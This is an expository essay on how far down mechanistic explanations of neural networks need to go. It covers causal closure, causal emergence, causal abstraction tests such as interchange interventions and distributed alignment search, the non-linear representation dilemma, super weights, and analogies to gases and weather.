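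A probe can be perfectly accurate at every layer even if its reading at one layer doesn't determine its reading at the next. Suppose that each layer has two dimensions and that a probe for honesty reads the first. Two texts with activations (3, 4) and (3, −4) both get a reading of 3. If the next layer adds the second entry to the first whenever the second is positive, the readings become 7 and 3. In a real transformer, attention also brings in information from other positions, so a closed description, whose values at one layer determine its values at the next, would usually have to cover several positions at once.

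Running a transformer involves chance only when the software picks a token. Within a single pass, the same text always produces the same activations. If a reading of 3 leads to a reading of 7 in 40% of cases, the 40% comes from the mix of texts that produced the 3, as in the mismatched system, so the forecast may fail when users start sending different texts.

The same problem can affect a disposition. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a test. It might have a 98% chance of refusing each request, or it might always refuse 98% of them and never refuse the rest. The test result would be the same, but in the second case, someone who finds a request the model never refuses will get an answer every time.

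Rosas and colleagues say that their notion of causal closure guarantees control only if researchers observe the whole system and the system's probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Neural networks meet the first condition, because researchers can observe every activation. But steering a network by adding a vector may produce activations that no ordinary text would produce, and measuring closure on ordinary texts can't show whether it holds for those activations.

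No useful description of a large model is likely to be exactly closed, so the size of the error and how fast it grows matter in practice. If a description predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will still be right after 100 steps only about 37% of the time. A description might therefore be good enough to predict one answer but not a long chain of reasoning.

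### Whether the base does all the causing

Even a closed higher level might only track what happens, while the lower level does all the causing. Kim's exclusion argument supports this conclusion. He developed it for the mind, but it also applies to a feature in a network:

1. The feature supervenes on the network's activations.
2. The activations, together with the weights, are already enough to cause the output.
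3. An effect doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, as when two bullets hit the same person at once.
4. Therefore the feature causes nothing, unless it is identical to something at the lower level.

Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) describes the worry as double-counting, because causes at two scales would be twice as many as necessary.

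The argument does little to support stopping at the weights. A network's weights supervene on the physical state of a chip, and that state is also enough to cause the output. So if the argument shows that features cause nothing, it shows the same about weights, and only the chip's physical state is a cause. Someone who accepts that weights are causes needs a reason to treat features differently.

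The philosopher Stephen Yablo replies that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about but no more specific than that. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson tile too, so Yablo concludes that the tile's redness is the better candidate for the cause.

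The philosopher of science James Woodward asks whether the lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that once the higher-level variable has a particular value, changing the details makes no further difference to the effect. This condition is close to causal closure. The matched system meets it, because whether a system in A is in state 1 or state 2 makes no difference to whether it moves to B, but in the mismatched system it makes a large difference.

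A defender of Kim can answer that these are standards for a good explanation, and that the scarlet tile was still enough to make the pigeon peck. Robertson and Wilson think explanations at different levels needn't compete. Lightning competes with a discarded match as an explanation of a bushfire, but not with climate change, because lightning explains the fire at the level of weather and climate change at the level of climate.

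People who want to predict or control a model can use a closed level whether or not its properties are causes in Kim's sense. That question matters more to people who want to know how a model produces its behaviour, and for them closure can be a drawback. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, notes that when large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on small-scale details, a wrong account of the details can still fit the evidence. For example, physicists can reproduce which forms water takes at different temperatures and pressures, sometimes very accurately, by treating its molecules as rigid bodies with a few point charges.

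### Whether a higher level can carry more causal information

Closure allows a higher level to predict its own future as well as the lower level can, but never better. Rosas and colleagues prove that the lower-level history always contains at least as much information about Z's future as the higher-level history does. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), arguing that the causal relationships in some systems are more informative at a higher level than at the lowest one, which he calls causal emergence.

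Hoel's measure is effective information, or EI. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what happens next. EI is the mutual information between the settings and their effects:

EI = (1/n) Σ D(effects of setting state s ‖ average effects over all settings)

D measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. EI is high when each state reliably leads to a different successor, and low when the next state is random or many states lead to the same successor.

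Hoel's simplest example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with equal probability, and state 8 always leads to itself. Setting the system to one of the first seven rules out only state 8 as the next state, which gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, of information. Setting it to state 8 determines the next state completely, which gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The average over all eight states is the effective information (EI), about 0.54 bits, which Hoel gives as 0.55. If the first seven states are grouped together, each of the two resulting groups always leads to itself, so EI rises to 1 bit at the higher level.

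Hoel also gives an example without randomness, a network of six logic gates in which many states lead to the same successor. Its EI is 2.43 bits for the individual gates and 3 bits for the best grouping. The example is relevant to neural networks because they also have no randomness within a single pass. Zhang proposes using a gain in EI to detect which level is proportional in Yablo's sense.

The main objection is that the gain comes from a change in the experiment. When working with individual states, the experimenter sets the system to state 8 one time in eight. After the grouping, the experimenter does so half the time. If the experimenter also chose state 8 half the time at the lower level, EI there would be 1 bit, and the advantage would disappear.

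The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised Hoel's theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts one of his points, that the higher level has no advantage on average if states are weighted by how often the system visits them. But it argues that this weighted version of the measure isn't traditionally a measure of causation, and it reports causal emergence with every other measure it tested. Hoel also defends setting the system to each state equally often by comparing this to a randomised trial. That may justify the experiment at each level separately, but it doesn't remove the worry about comparing scores from two different experiments.

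Hoel's higher-level interventions are also ambiguous, as *Causal Emergence* (2022) points out. Hoel defines setting a group as the average of setting each of its members. In the mismatched system, this gives "set the system to A" a 0.4 chance of leading to B, but someone who tried it would get a chance of 0.1 or 0.7, depending on which member of A they set, so the definition hides the failure of closure. It does no harm in the eight-state example, where none of the first seven states can lead to state 8. The higher level there is closed, so people could use it whatever its EI.

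Hoel has since revised the theory. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) divides a system's causal workings among all the levels that contribute to them, instead of looking for one best level. Jansma and Hoel's *Engineering Emergence* (2025) classifies systems as "top-heavy" or "bottom-heavy" according to where most of the causal contribution lies. The revised theory is closer to pluralism than to the claim that a higher level does better than the base. The case for stopping at an intermediate level requires only that the level do as well as the base.

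### Measurements in trained networks

No one seems to have measured closure in a large language model. Researchers have applied related ideas to other trained networks, but most of their measures test for something other than closure.

*Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, 2020) defines a layer's effective information (EI) as how much its outputs reveal about its inputs when those inputs are random, and tracks how EI changes during training. EI measures how well a layer's connections transmit changes, but doesn't show whether a coarser description of the layer would do as well.

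Applying EI to a neural network also requires extra assumptions. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) points out that the usual formula doesn't suit a network, because a network's output is an exact function of its input. The study therefore treats the output as the centre of a bell curve whose width depends on the network's prediction errors, and it chooses a range for the inputs. The resulting score partly reflects those choices.

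*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses a measure that needs no interventions. It tracks a learned summary V of a network's neurons Y throughout training and calculates

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Y_i now; V next)

where the sum runs over the individual neurons. If Ψ is positive, the summary predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of the neurons added together. But closure requires a comparison with all the neurons jointly, and they may hold information that no single neuron has. A summary could therefore have a positive Ψ and still be far from closed.

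*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) comes much closer to a test of closure. It studies a small transformer whose tokens belong to objects, which in turn belong to larger composites. The researchers replaced the vector for each visible token with the average vector for its object, which removed the token's identity and position but kept the object. They then used a probe to check whether the model still went on to represent the composite. They also changed the object information while keeping the token's identity. The results supported their hypothesis that the model builds composites from objects, so the differences between tokens of the same object seem to matter little for that step. Interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs, are similar.

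The most direct test is in *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026), which tests whether two numbers can summarise the internal state of trained recurrent networks (networks that update the same set of activations at every step). The two numbers identified the network's broad state and were closed for a single step, meaning that their current values were enough to predict their next ones. A model fitted afterwards, using only those numbers, predicted moves between broad states with an error of 0.051 (0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible). The fit held only partly when the two numbers were defined in the study's main way.

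The researchers then removed the two numbers from the networks' activations. The remaining activations scored 59.7% as high as the full activations on large-scale structure and 80.2% as high on drift, the finer movement within and between states. The two numbers and the remaining activations may contain some of the same information, so these percentages can't be read as shares of a whole. But they suggest that the two numbers were enough to predict the next broad state but not the path the network took to it.

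## How to test whether a higher-level description is true of a network

A network follows an algorithm if it gives the same answers and reaches them through the same intermediate steps. Researchers test whether the steps match by changing a value partway through the network's computation and checking whether its answer changes as the algorithm's would after the corresponding change.

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published an influential definition in 2019, for causal models of any kind, and Atticus Geiger and several co-authors adapted it to neural networks. It needs a map, written τ, that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every permitted change i,

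τ(network run on x with change i) = algorithm run on τ(x) with change τ(i)

When an algorithm correctly describes a network, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) divides the simplification from network to algorithm into leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. As with closure, the omitted details must make no difference, but here the condition applies to every step of a stated algorithm.

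### Swapping one intermediate value

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test using a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first works out S = a + b, stores it somewhere, and then adds c. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at the place where S should be. If the hypothesis is right, they encode S = 9.
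3. Run the base input again, but copy the saved activations into that place. The network should now add 9 and 3 and answer 12.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis, but some rival hypotheses also predict it. Each number in the source is 3 more than the matching number in the base, so copying the sum of any two of them raises the answer by 6. A source whose numbers each differ from the base by a different amount would distinguish between these hypotheses.

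| What the copied activations encode | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tried

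If each of the three numbers can be any digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ways to pair a base input with a source input, so researchers usually test only a sample of the pairs.

The last row of the table shows a case that the test catches and a probe can miss. A probe might read a + b perfectly from activations that the network never uses, but swapping those activations would leave the answer at 6. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe succeeds on unused activations like these.

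The method was also tried on two trained models. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, when both contain words such as "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT got 88% right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The swaps gave evidence that the BERT model partly followed a step-by-step logical procedure. The LSTM failed the test, because the swaps gave no such evidence for it.

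### Finding a value that several neurons share

The 2021 method assumed that each variable in the algorithm had its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how that assumption can go wrong. Their example is a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

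h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) produces a sum above 1.8, with 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88.

Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron stores x₁. The base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying x₁ = 1 into the base should make both inputs 1, so the network should output "true". But the first neuron's source activation of 0.60 and the second neuron's base activation of 0.94 sum to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the two inputs separately. The two activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. After rotating them back, the first coordinate is x₁, the second is x₂, and every swap produces the expected output.

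Distributed alignment search finds a rotation like this automatically. Researchers choose a layer and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy, then start from an arbitrary rotation. For each pair of inputs, they rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network. They then adjust the rotation, but not the network, to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, and repeat.

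One experiment used the hierarchical equality task, in which a network receives two pairs of items and must determine whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that labels each pair "same" or "different" and then compares the labels matched a trained network on 100% of swaps.

In another experiment that also gave 100%, a language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The hypothesis was that the model stores whether the first word implies the second. But the place that passed the test held the separate identities of the two words. These were enough to work out the relation, but the model hadn't worked it out there. In the equality task, by contrast, the researchers couldn't break the stored verdicts down into the identities of the items.

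### When only some of the swaps work

Scores are often well below 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers perfectly, then looked for each possible partial sum in each layer. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, each partial sum matched the results of some swaps but not others. The sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the sums of the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine those two before it reaches the third.

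A description that passes 70% of swaps might be roughly right, or it might be misleading about what the network does. Pîslar and colleagues address this by using different descriptions for different inputs and leaving some inputs without any description of the intermediate steps. They define a hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs for which it describes those steps. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, they compared how many inputs each hypothesis could cover without a failed swap. The best single description covered about half, while one combination of descriptions covered 88%.

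The drawback of this method is that it sorts the inputs by which swaps worked, so the resulting groups may not follow a rule anybody could state in advance. At the other extreme, the hypothesis that the network simply computes the total passes every swap in every layer but doesn't explain how the network computes it.

### A map that makes any algorithm fit

A rotation is a limited kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

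- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
- For each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the activations produces that answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

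The proof relies on the map being free to transform activations both when reading them and when writing them back. There are only as many possible texts as whole numbers, but a single activation, treated as a real number, can take far more values. A map can therefore rewrite a layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. Each coordinate then contains enough information to determine the value of any variable in any algorithm.

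A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, and usually no single input would have produced that combination. The map has to convert the combination back into activations, and nothing restricts which ones. It can therefore convert it into activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

If the map from an algorithm's variables to the network's activations is unrestricted, the algorithm can pass every swap test even if the network doesn't compute it. For example, an algorithm can add a, b and c by computing S = a − b, then adding 2b and c. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 7, 9), replacing the base's S with the source's should give −3 + 4 + 3 = 4. The map can send this combination of S, b and c to any activations for which the network outputs 4, and do the same for every other combination. All the swaps then succeed, even though the subtraction happens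 in the map rather than the network.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so no actual network meets the theorem's assumptions exactly. A map can also exist without anyone being able to find it. The experiments are therefore as important as the theorem. In them, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network and trained it in the same way.

On the hierarchical equality task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer of the trained network than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its equality comparisons. With the flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The map also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

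The results were starker for language models. The experiment used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and the indirect-object task, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. It compared the models with an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models ever learned the task, but with random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps.

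The theorem doesn't cover those cases, since it assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has no procedure for finding indirect objects, but it keeps enough information about the text for a trained map to work out the answer and write it into the model. A perfect score with a flexible map is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how the model works.

One algorithm for the equality task scored near 50% with every kind of map. It copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small for this algorithm.

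### The dilemma for anyone who wants to stop at the algorithm

Researchers who allow only rotations can reject a description, but they assume that the network stores each variable along straight directions. If it doesn't, they can reject a true description. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols break this assumption by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position. Researchers can avoid this mistake by allowing any map, but then every description passes the test.

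This is especially awkward for the higher-level view, because an algorithmic description was supposed to let people ignore how the network carries it out. Whether the description passes the test depends on which maps they allow between it and the network, and to justify allowing one map and not another, they would have to know how the network encodes information.

Supervenience had a similar weakness. So many higher-level facts depend on the activations that dependence alone can't pick out the useful ones. Adding interventions was supposed to make the requirement stricter, but it hardly does when the maps are unrestricted.

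### Many explanations for one small network

There are other sources of trouble besides flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took a network small enough to search exhaustively and counted how many explanations passed the usual tests. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

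A search of every possible circuit in the network found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each neuron in a circuit could then be interpreted as a logical operation that fitted its activations. There were about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 across all 85. A search in the other direction started from two candidate algorithms and used swaps to look for them in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

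Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

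These numbers may make the problem look worse than it is. With only six hidden neurons, 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and two explanations count as different even if they only place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to expose a wrong interpretation. When the researchers trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as operations were added, up to about four. A language model has to use its neurons for far more than that. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in such models, but think that anyone who relies on this should show why.

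Having many explanations may not matter if any of them would work. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different things but predict the same results. Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about distributed alignment search. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can change the answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, in which case its success does not show what the network usually does. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model.

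That answer is good enough for controlling the model in situations like those already tested, but less reassuring for predicting what it will do in new ones. Networks A and B, which compute the absolute value with different weights, agree on every input but give different outputs when someone steers them by adding to a neuron's activation.

### Making the test harder to pass

One reply is to keep the maps simple, and Sutter and colleagues' data give it some support. In their 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training, whereas the rotation's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that the rotation measures something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the rotation sometimes scored higher on the task than the model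 itself, so even a rotation may learn part of the answer.

Researchers who work with probes argued about this years ago, because a complicated probe can learn a property instead of finding it in the model. They tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one solution. At a minimum, researchers could run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. If both are 100%, the result is no evidence for the description. If the trained network scores much higher, that is some evidence, though it doesn't show that the description is the only one that fits.

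Testing on new kinds of input is a stronger check. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy on the indirect-object task was low because the map had learned particular names rather than the role of an indirect object.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a philosophical reason to care about this by comparing the theorem to Hilary Putnam's and John Searle's arguments that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects implement almost any program. Under their principle of "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after redescribing the system's variables.

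They don't think the theorem makes this principle empty. The proof gives a method for controlling the network in the algorithm's terms, and for one precisely specified behaviour, it is hard to see what more a causal explanation should provide. In practice, the method may be far too complicated to follow. But people usually want to know what a system will do in new situations, which requires a map that fits how the system really works.

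Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are related in the same way. If she does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two answers, she should also be able to do it with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, her mental representation of "these two match" covered faces at best, not matching in general. They also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

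This reply restores more of the test's power than the others do, because a false description can fail on new inputs whatever kind of map it uses. The reply's value still depends on the range of new inputs people think to try.

Another approach is to choose between explanations by their explanatory virtues, the philosophers' term for qualities such as simplicity and breadth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend this for neural networks. They also require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's own activations, not just its outputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn simplicity into something measurable:

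total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover what the network computes

One approach is to set a limit on how inaccurate an explanation may be and look for the shortest explanation within that limit. The explanation of each part must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does. This rules out describing a component as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component but too vague to be useful.

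Including the map's length in the measure of simplicity deals with the silly way of adding, because a map that lists an answer for every combination would be far longer than a rotation. Simplicity helps less with the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Length also depends on what the reader already knows. Simplicity is a sensible way to rank explanations, but the shortest one can still be false.

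*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a more modest method, which tests whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying that algorithm. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. If the networks share an algorithm, a network's own variants should resemble it no more closely than the other network does. A score near 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks, and a score near 0 means it distinguishes them easily.

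One check of this used transformers built by hand to recognise whether ten numbers were a reordering of 1 to 10. Four of their algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, although all the networks did the task almost perfectly. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

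The first of these results is unusually convincing because the right answer was known in advance. But the method measures resemblance with linear maps, so it depends on the same assumption that caused the dilemma. For the language models, it also required earlier circuit research to identify which parts were safe to alter.

### Whether the lowest level escapes the problem

A complete list of the weights has no competing interpretations, since it is simply the network, but that doesn't make it the better explanation. Méloux and colleagues had every weight of their XOR network and still couldn't determine from the weights which of the 45,543 interpretations to believe. Any description shorter than the full list requires choosing among such interpretations.

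Circuits, like algorithms, are shorter than the full list, so several different ones may fit the same network equally well. In the XOR counts, more circuits than algorithms fit, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers tested only two of the 56 algorithms they could have tested. When a circuit reproduces most of a behaviour in a large model, as Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects did, other circuits might do so equally well.

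Low-level claims have an advantage over claims that rely on flexible maps, because a description of a circuit in terms of the network's own neurons has no map to adjust. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, leaving the neurons as they were generally gave the lowest scores, so a description that passes under that condition has met a harder test. The advantage shrinks when the circuit consists of features from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, because researchers have to train those as well.

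Going lower also gives researchers more facts that an explanation has to fit. They can test whether the network still does the task after they remove the supposed circuit, or require, as in parameter decomposition, that the parts add up to all the weights. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should give a causal justification for leaving a component out of an explanation. These checks can rule out explanations that agree on every output. This supports Olah's view that researchers should use the lowest level to check claims at higher levels, but it gives no reason to write the final explanation in terms of weights.

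## Where comparisons with gases, weather, brains and software hold and where they fail

Tests on networks have not settled how far down an explanation must go, so both sides also argue by comparison. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in their AI Frontiers article that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air. Researchers who favour lower levels compare networks with compiled programs. In each of these systems, people can leave out the details for a particular reason, and the comparison supports doing the same for a network only if that reason applies there too.

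### Gases

A litre of air contains about 10²² molecules, and an engineer can predict its pressure without knowing where any of them is, because their individual effects average out. If N molecules move independently, the number in the left half of a container typically differs from N/2 by a fraction of about 1/√N. That fraction is 10% for 100 molecules and 10⁻¹¹ for 10²², which is too small for any pressure gauge to detect. Averaging works this well only if the molecules are roughly independent and none contributes much more than the others.

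Language models fail the second requirement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single parameter, the "super weight", to zero can stop a model from producing meaningful text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises about a thousandfold. Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, adds that removing thousands of other unusually large weights does little harm, even when some are larger than the super weight.

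Super weights sit in the MLPs, usually in an early layer. Each one produces an enormous activation that persists through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Without a super weight, the model assigns more probability to common words such as "the" and less to meaningful ones.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models using the published locations, and all five collapsed. OLMo-7B's perplexity, for example, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect, but they may have removed the wrong ones. One of these unaffected models was Llama-3.2-1B. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the neurons whose removal does the most damage and found four whose removal ruins the instruction-tuned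 version of that model.

Individual neurons can have far more influence on a neural network than any molecule has on a gas. Qin and colleagues found small sets of critical neurons in all 21 models they tested, and disabling them caused sudden damage. They gave one 70-billion-parameter model the question "What is the capital of France?" and disabled three neurons in turn. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third.

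How evenly a model spreads influence depends partly on its design. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which replace each large MLP with many smaller ones (the experts) and use only a few of them for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, and its average score on difficult tests fell from 75.64 to 1.81. Removing experts at random left it at 75.53. But Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single critical weights in models of this type and found them in only one, Qwen3-MoE. Wesel suggests that training usually prevents such weights by penalising uneven use of the experts, but the experiment was small and didn't test this explanation.

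These results show that a network's parts differ greatly in importance, but not that a higher-level description of a working model will fail. A gas law has to hold while the molecules move, whereas a model's weights stay the same while people use it, so a description can treat the super weight as fixed. The input text does change, so sensitivity to the input is the fairer test.

The evidence here is mixed. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that a small constraint in the prompt can make a chat model's answer much less comprehensive. When the models wrote the answer in two passes, their answers met the same constraint and stayed comprehensive, so the models had not lost the ability to write such answers. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models. The models often still answered correctly,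 though their accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased.

Garg and Beck also compared the models' internal responses in successes and failures. They estimated the effect of the damage by assuming that the response was proportional to the damage. For the largest changes, this estimate was about eight times further off in the failures than in the successes. Small disturbances therefore seem to fade where the network responds almost linearly but cause failures where it doesn't. An intermediate description had modest success in predicting the failures. A probe that read the first layer's activations scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

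### Laws about averages

Some properties of networks do behave like the pressure of a gas. The best known is the loss, which measures a model's average error in predicting text. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate it to the size of the model, often in the form

L = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, E is the error that no model can avoid, and researchers fit A and α to the data. If α were 0.3, a model ten times as large would have half the avoidable error. Nobody needs to know a single weight to use the formula. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists such laws alongside Boyle's law for gases.

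Networks also become simpler in some respects as they get very wide, much as a gas does when it has more molecules. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews work on networks with random weights, where each neuron adds up many small, independent contributions. As the layers get wider, each neuron's total follows a bell curve more closely, and a few numbers describe the network's possible outputs. But the result concerns untrained networks, and training adjusts the weights together, so they are no longer independent.

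The closest match with a gas comes from Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*. They studied networks whose output doesn't change if someone multiplies all the weights by the same positive number. If training continues for long enough, the weights keep moving but their overall size settles down. Under a simplified model of the randomness in training, this size obeys the ideal gas law:

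pV = RT

Here V is half the squared length of the list of weights, p is the strength of the penalty on large weights, T is the amount of noise in training and R depends only on the number of weights. At a fixed T, doubling the penalty halves V.

A simple law predicts the overall size of a network's weights, even though the weights interact strongly, unlike the molecules of an ideal gas. Simple large-scale laws therefore don't require parts that don't interact, which is encouraging for people who hope to find higher-level laws. But this law doesn't describe what the model does, because the overall size of the weights is assumed to have no effect on the output.

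Scaling laws have a similar limitation. If a model started to behave badly on one token in a million, and its error on those tokens rose by 10 units, its average error would rise by only 0.00001, and nobody would notice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges that its proposed theory would describe coarse statistics and average cases. Theorists would be the physicists of deep learning, and interpretability researchers would be its biologists.

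A forest may be a better comparison than a gas. The online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* quotes the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who say that a forest's overall mix of species can be roughly predictable even when nobody can tell which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy. They think most ecosystems have too few parts, and too many important local interactions, to average out the way a gas does. Similarly, a developer may be able to predict a model's average error but not its answer to a particular request.

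### Weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell will change. Its equations come from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and physicists knew them before there were computers to solve them.

Forecasters can leave out molecules because they are so much smaller than weather systems. Near the ground, a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so even a tiny parcel of air settles almost at once into a state that a few numbers can describe. Clouds are harder to leave out because many are smaller than a cell in the forecast model's grid but still affect conditions there. Forecasters therefore add formulas that estimate the clouds' average effect from the cell's temperature and moisture.

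It is hard to say what would play the part of the weather equations in a network. Researchers know the network's arithmetic exactly, but that corresponds to the motion of the molecules. They also know the equation for training, which in its simplest form is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls equations like this the "equations of motion" of deep learning. They describe how every weight changes during training, though, and not how a trained model's features or dispositions affect one another.

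The true counterpart would be a set of equations about those features or dispositions, but nobody has one for large language models. A probe for honesty is more like a thermometer. People with thermometers but no equations can measure today's temperature and guess that tomorrow's will be similar, but they can't predict when a storm will change it.

Forecasters correct for clouds with a formula that estimates their effect from the values on the grid, so it also applies to weather that hasn't happened yet. Interpretability has no good counterpart to this formula either. In Anthropic's circuit tracing, the features miss part of the computation, so the researchers measure the missing part on each prompt and add it back.

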